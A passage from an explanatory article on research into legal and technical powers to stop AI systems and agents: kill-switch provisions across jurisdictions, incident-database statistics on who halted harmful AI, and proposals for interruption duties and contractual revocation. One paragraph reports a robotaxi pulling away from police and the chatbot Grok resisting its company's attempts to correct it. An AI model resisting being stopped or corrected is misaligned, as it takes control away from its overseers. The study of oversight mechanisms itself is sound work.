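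| Measure | Legal status in December 2026 | Who besides the builder or operator could trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enacted in 2024, with duties for high-risk systems starting in stages | Nobody |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | In force, with the shutdown article dating from 2020 | The head of any central government agency |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | In force since March 2026 | The responsible government agencies, after a serious incident |
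| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House in July, not passed | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Senate bill 5417 | Not passed, apparently blocked in September | Government officials at most |
| Representative Kean's bill | Introduced, not passed | Government officials at most |
| California's executive order | Issued on 18 September | Nobody yet, since its aim is to advance the creation of a switch |
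| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The federal government |

Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to have a "stop" button or something similar that halts them in a safe state. The builder has to provide it, and the person the operator assigns to oversee the system may press it. Perez finds that no public authority may do so. Article 93 lets the European Commission make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 would be a more orderly basis for a withdrawal like the one in June, but it applies to a model on the market, not to one customer's agent.

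Korea's provision looks stronger. An agency head can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the minister responsible can only recommend that companies build an emergency shutdown, so an agency could order a company to activate one that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because so many agencies hold it and none has staff organised for the task.

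The table has no row in which a victim, website or customer could trigger a stop. Under the EU Act, anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

### Seven of forty instruments

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to be able to stop it. These are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law.

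Only the EU Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the two Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others mostly provide for suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it. None of the forty provides for stopping an agent at several points at once. The companies' policies are no stronger. Those from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or release, but not what to do about a model that is already running.

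Perez analyses stopping powers along four dimensions: what someone can interrupt (technical affordances), who may interrupt it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies a stop (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing).

The bicycle shop does badly on all four, but standing is the least familiar problem. Railways dealt with it by trusting everyone who worked near the track. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and fog-signalmen to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a train's wheels. A driver who heard one had to stop without first deciding whether the person who placed it was right.

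AI laws rely mostly on what the companies involved know. In the EU, an operator must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed is dangerous. But the builder writes the instructions, and the operator usually can't inspect the model. A software company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the builder's legal duties, even though the builder may still run the model and have more control over it.

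California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, and to do so within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the agency that receives the report should do with it, or gives the agency power to stop the system.

### Who stopped the AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez also tried to measure how often harmful AI gets stopped, using the AI Incident Database, a public, nonprofit-run catalogue. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop the method, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classify the remaining 1,400. Rules fixed in advance settled most disagreements, and Perez decided the hardest cases. Removing 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

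In 972 of those, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The remaining 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

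Governments, courts, platforms and cloud companies together made 133 of the stops. Most of these organizations were presumably outsiders to the system they stopped, so outsiders stopped the AI in roughly 11% of all incidents. The automatic cut-off, which is closest to what people imagine when they hear "kill switch", was the rarest kind of stop.

The 80% is not a failure rate for attempts to stop AI, because many harms are over before anyone can react, and Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete. In 2016, for example, a driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot went under a truck, and no later investigation could count as a stop. The database also depends on what people report, and an agent that someone switched off in time rarely makes the news. On the other hand, Perez counted the remaining doubtful cases as stops, and counting them as failures to stop would raise the figure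 to about 86%.

The coders also judged whether someone could have stopped the system. They found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, one was available but nobody used it, which is the problem DigiCert's critics complained of. In the other 632, either the legal authority to carry out or compel a stop was missing (506 cases) or the technology was (126).

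This suggests that new legal powers would help more than new technology for stopping AI, but the evidence is fairly weak. The two models' labels matched on only about 60% of incidents for whether a stop was feasible, compared with about 80% for what had stopped the system. Perez has no agreement figure for whether authority or technology was missing. One rule also favours the legal explanation by requiring the coders to classify all harm from deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap.

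For agents the result is reversed. The data include 120 incidents with systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Something stopped 32% of these incidents, compared with 18% of those with ordinary AI tools. Where a stop was possible but absent, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots, which need a way to notice a pedestrian in time. Only six involved software agents, so the data are very weak evidence about the furniture shop's agent. The data also predate the events of June and July 2026.

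Perez found only two systems in the record that resisted being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which resisted its company's first attempts to correct it in 2025. This is not very reassuring, since half of the recorded incidents date from 2024 or earlier.

### A duty to keep a stop at every point

Perez proposes that everyone who controls a point where an agent can be interrupted should have to maintain a way to stop it there and use it when ordered. An agency could send emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. Each order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, limit disruption to other customers and state what must happen before the agent may run again. It would expire after a short time unless the agency showed it was still needed.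 The companies involved would have to agree on a plan before the agent starts work.

This would fill the largest gap in the Kill Switch Act. In Colgan and colleagues' example, an agency could order the data centre company to disconnect the firm's machines, which would avoid the legal obstacles to cutting off the building's electricity. The agency would still have to find the right building. It would have a harder time with a hobbyist's computer at home, where only the person running the agent has a duty to stop it.

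The plan would also address the limits of voluntary cooperation. When the Conficker worm spread in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and internet providers formed a voluntary group to contain it. A participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The companies behind one agent might cooperate just as well in an emergency, or one might decline and leave its part running.

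Emergency orders would be for serious and imminent harm, so the cancelled bicycle orders probably wouldn't qualify. Perez also proposes that the law could require a delay before certain actions become final, which might help more. This could mean holding a payment before it settles, keeping a deleted file recoverable or delaying a message. If the mail company held the agent's letters for an hour, any written in the hour before somebody raised the alarm would still be unsent. The delay would be a nuisance for a shop that wants to answer customers quickly, and Perez would limit it to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait.

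Perez also wants authorities to be required to respond when an operator gives them credible evidence that a high-risk system should stop. The authority would have to evaluate that evidence and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. This wouldn't help Hugging Face, which was a victim and not an operator, although it had better evidence than anyone else outside OpenAI. Giving victims the same right would make sense.

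A victim's complaint need not stop the agent automatically. On modern British trains, pulling the passenger alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where it is safe to stop. An authority or a payment company could treat complaints about agents similarly, pausing an agent's refunds at once but checking before it switches off a hospital's software. It would also have to respond to the people who complain. In 2013, passengers at Holland Park station in London pulled the alarm in a smoky carriage. When they saw no response, about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

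### Revoking an agent's authority by contract

Contracts can create powers to stop an agent without an act of Congress. California's AI Transparency Act already relies on them, but only to ensure that some AI systems can mark their output as AI-generated. If a company licenses such a system and removes that ability, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the company must stop using the system. The state's Attorney General, a county counsel or a city attorney can sue to enforce this. Legislators could write a similar rule for an agent that attacks other people's computers, although 96 hours would be far too long.

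Revoking an agent's authority on paper doesn't cancel its tokens. If the furniture shop's owner lands and tells the software company that the agent may no longer pay refunds, the payment company will keep paying them until somebody tells it too. The contract therefore needs to specify which companies must be told, how soon they must act and which credentials they must cancel. It should also cover work the agent has already queued.

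The bicycle shop's owner is not a party to any of these contracts, but in many legal systems two companies can give an outsider an enforceable right by saying so clearly in their agreement. The mail company could promise in its terms to pause an automated mailbox within an hour if someone shows that it is sending false messages in their name. The company has little reason to make that promise today, but it would have one if the law made it pay for part of the damage after ignoring good evidence.
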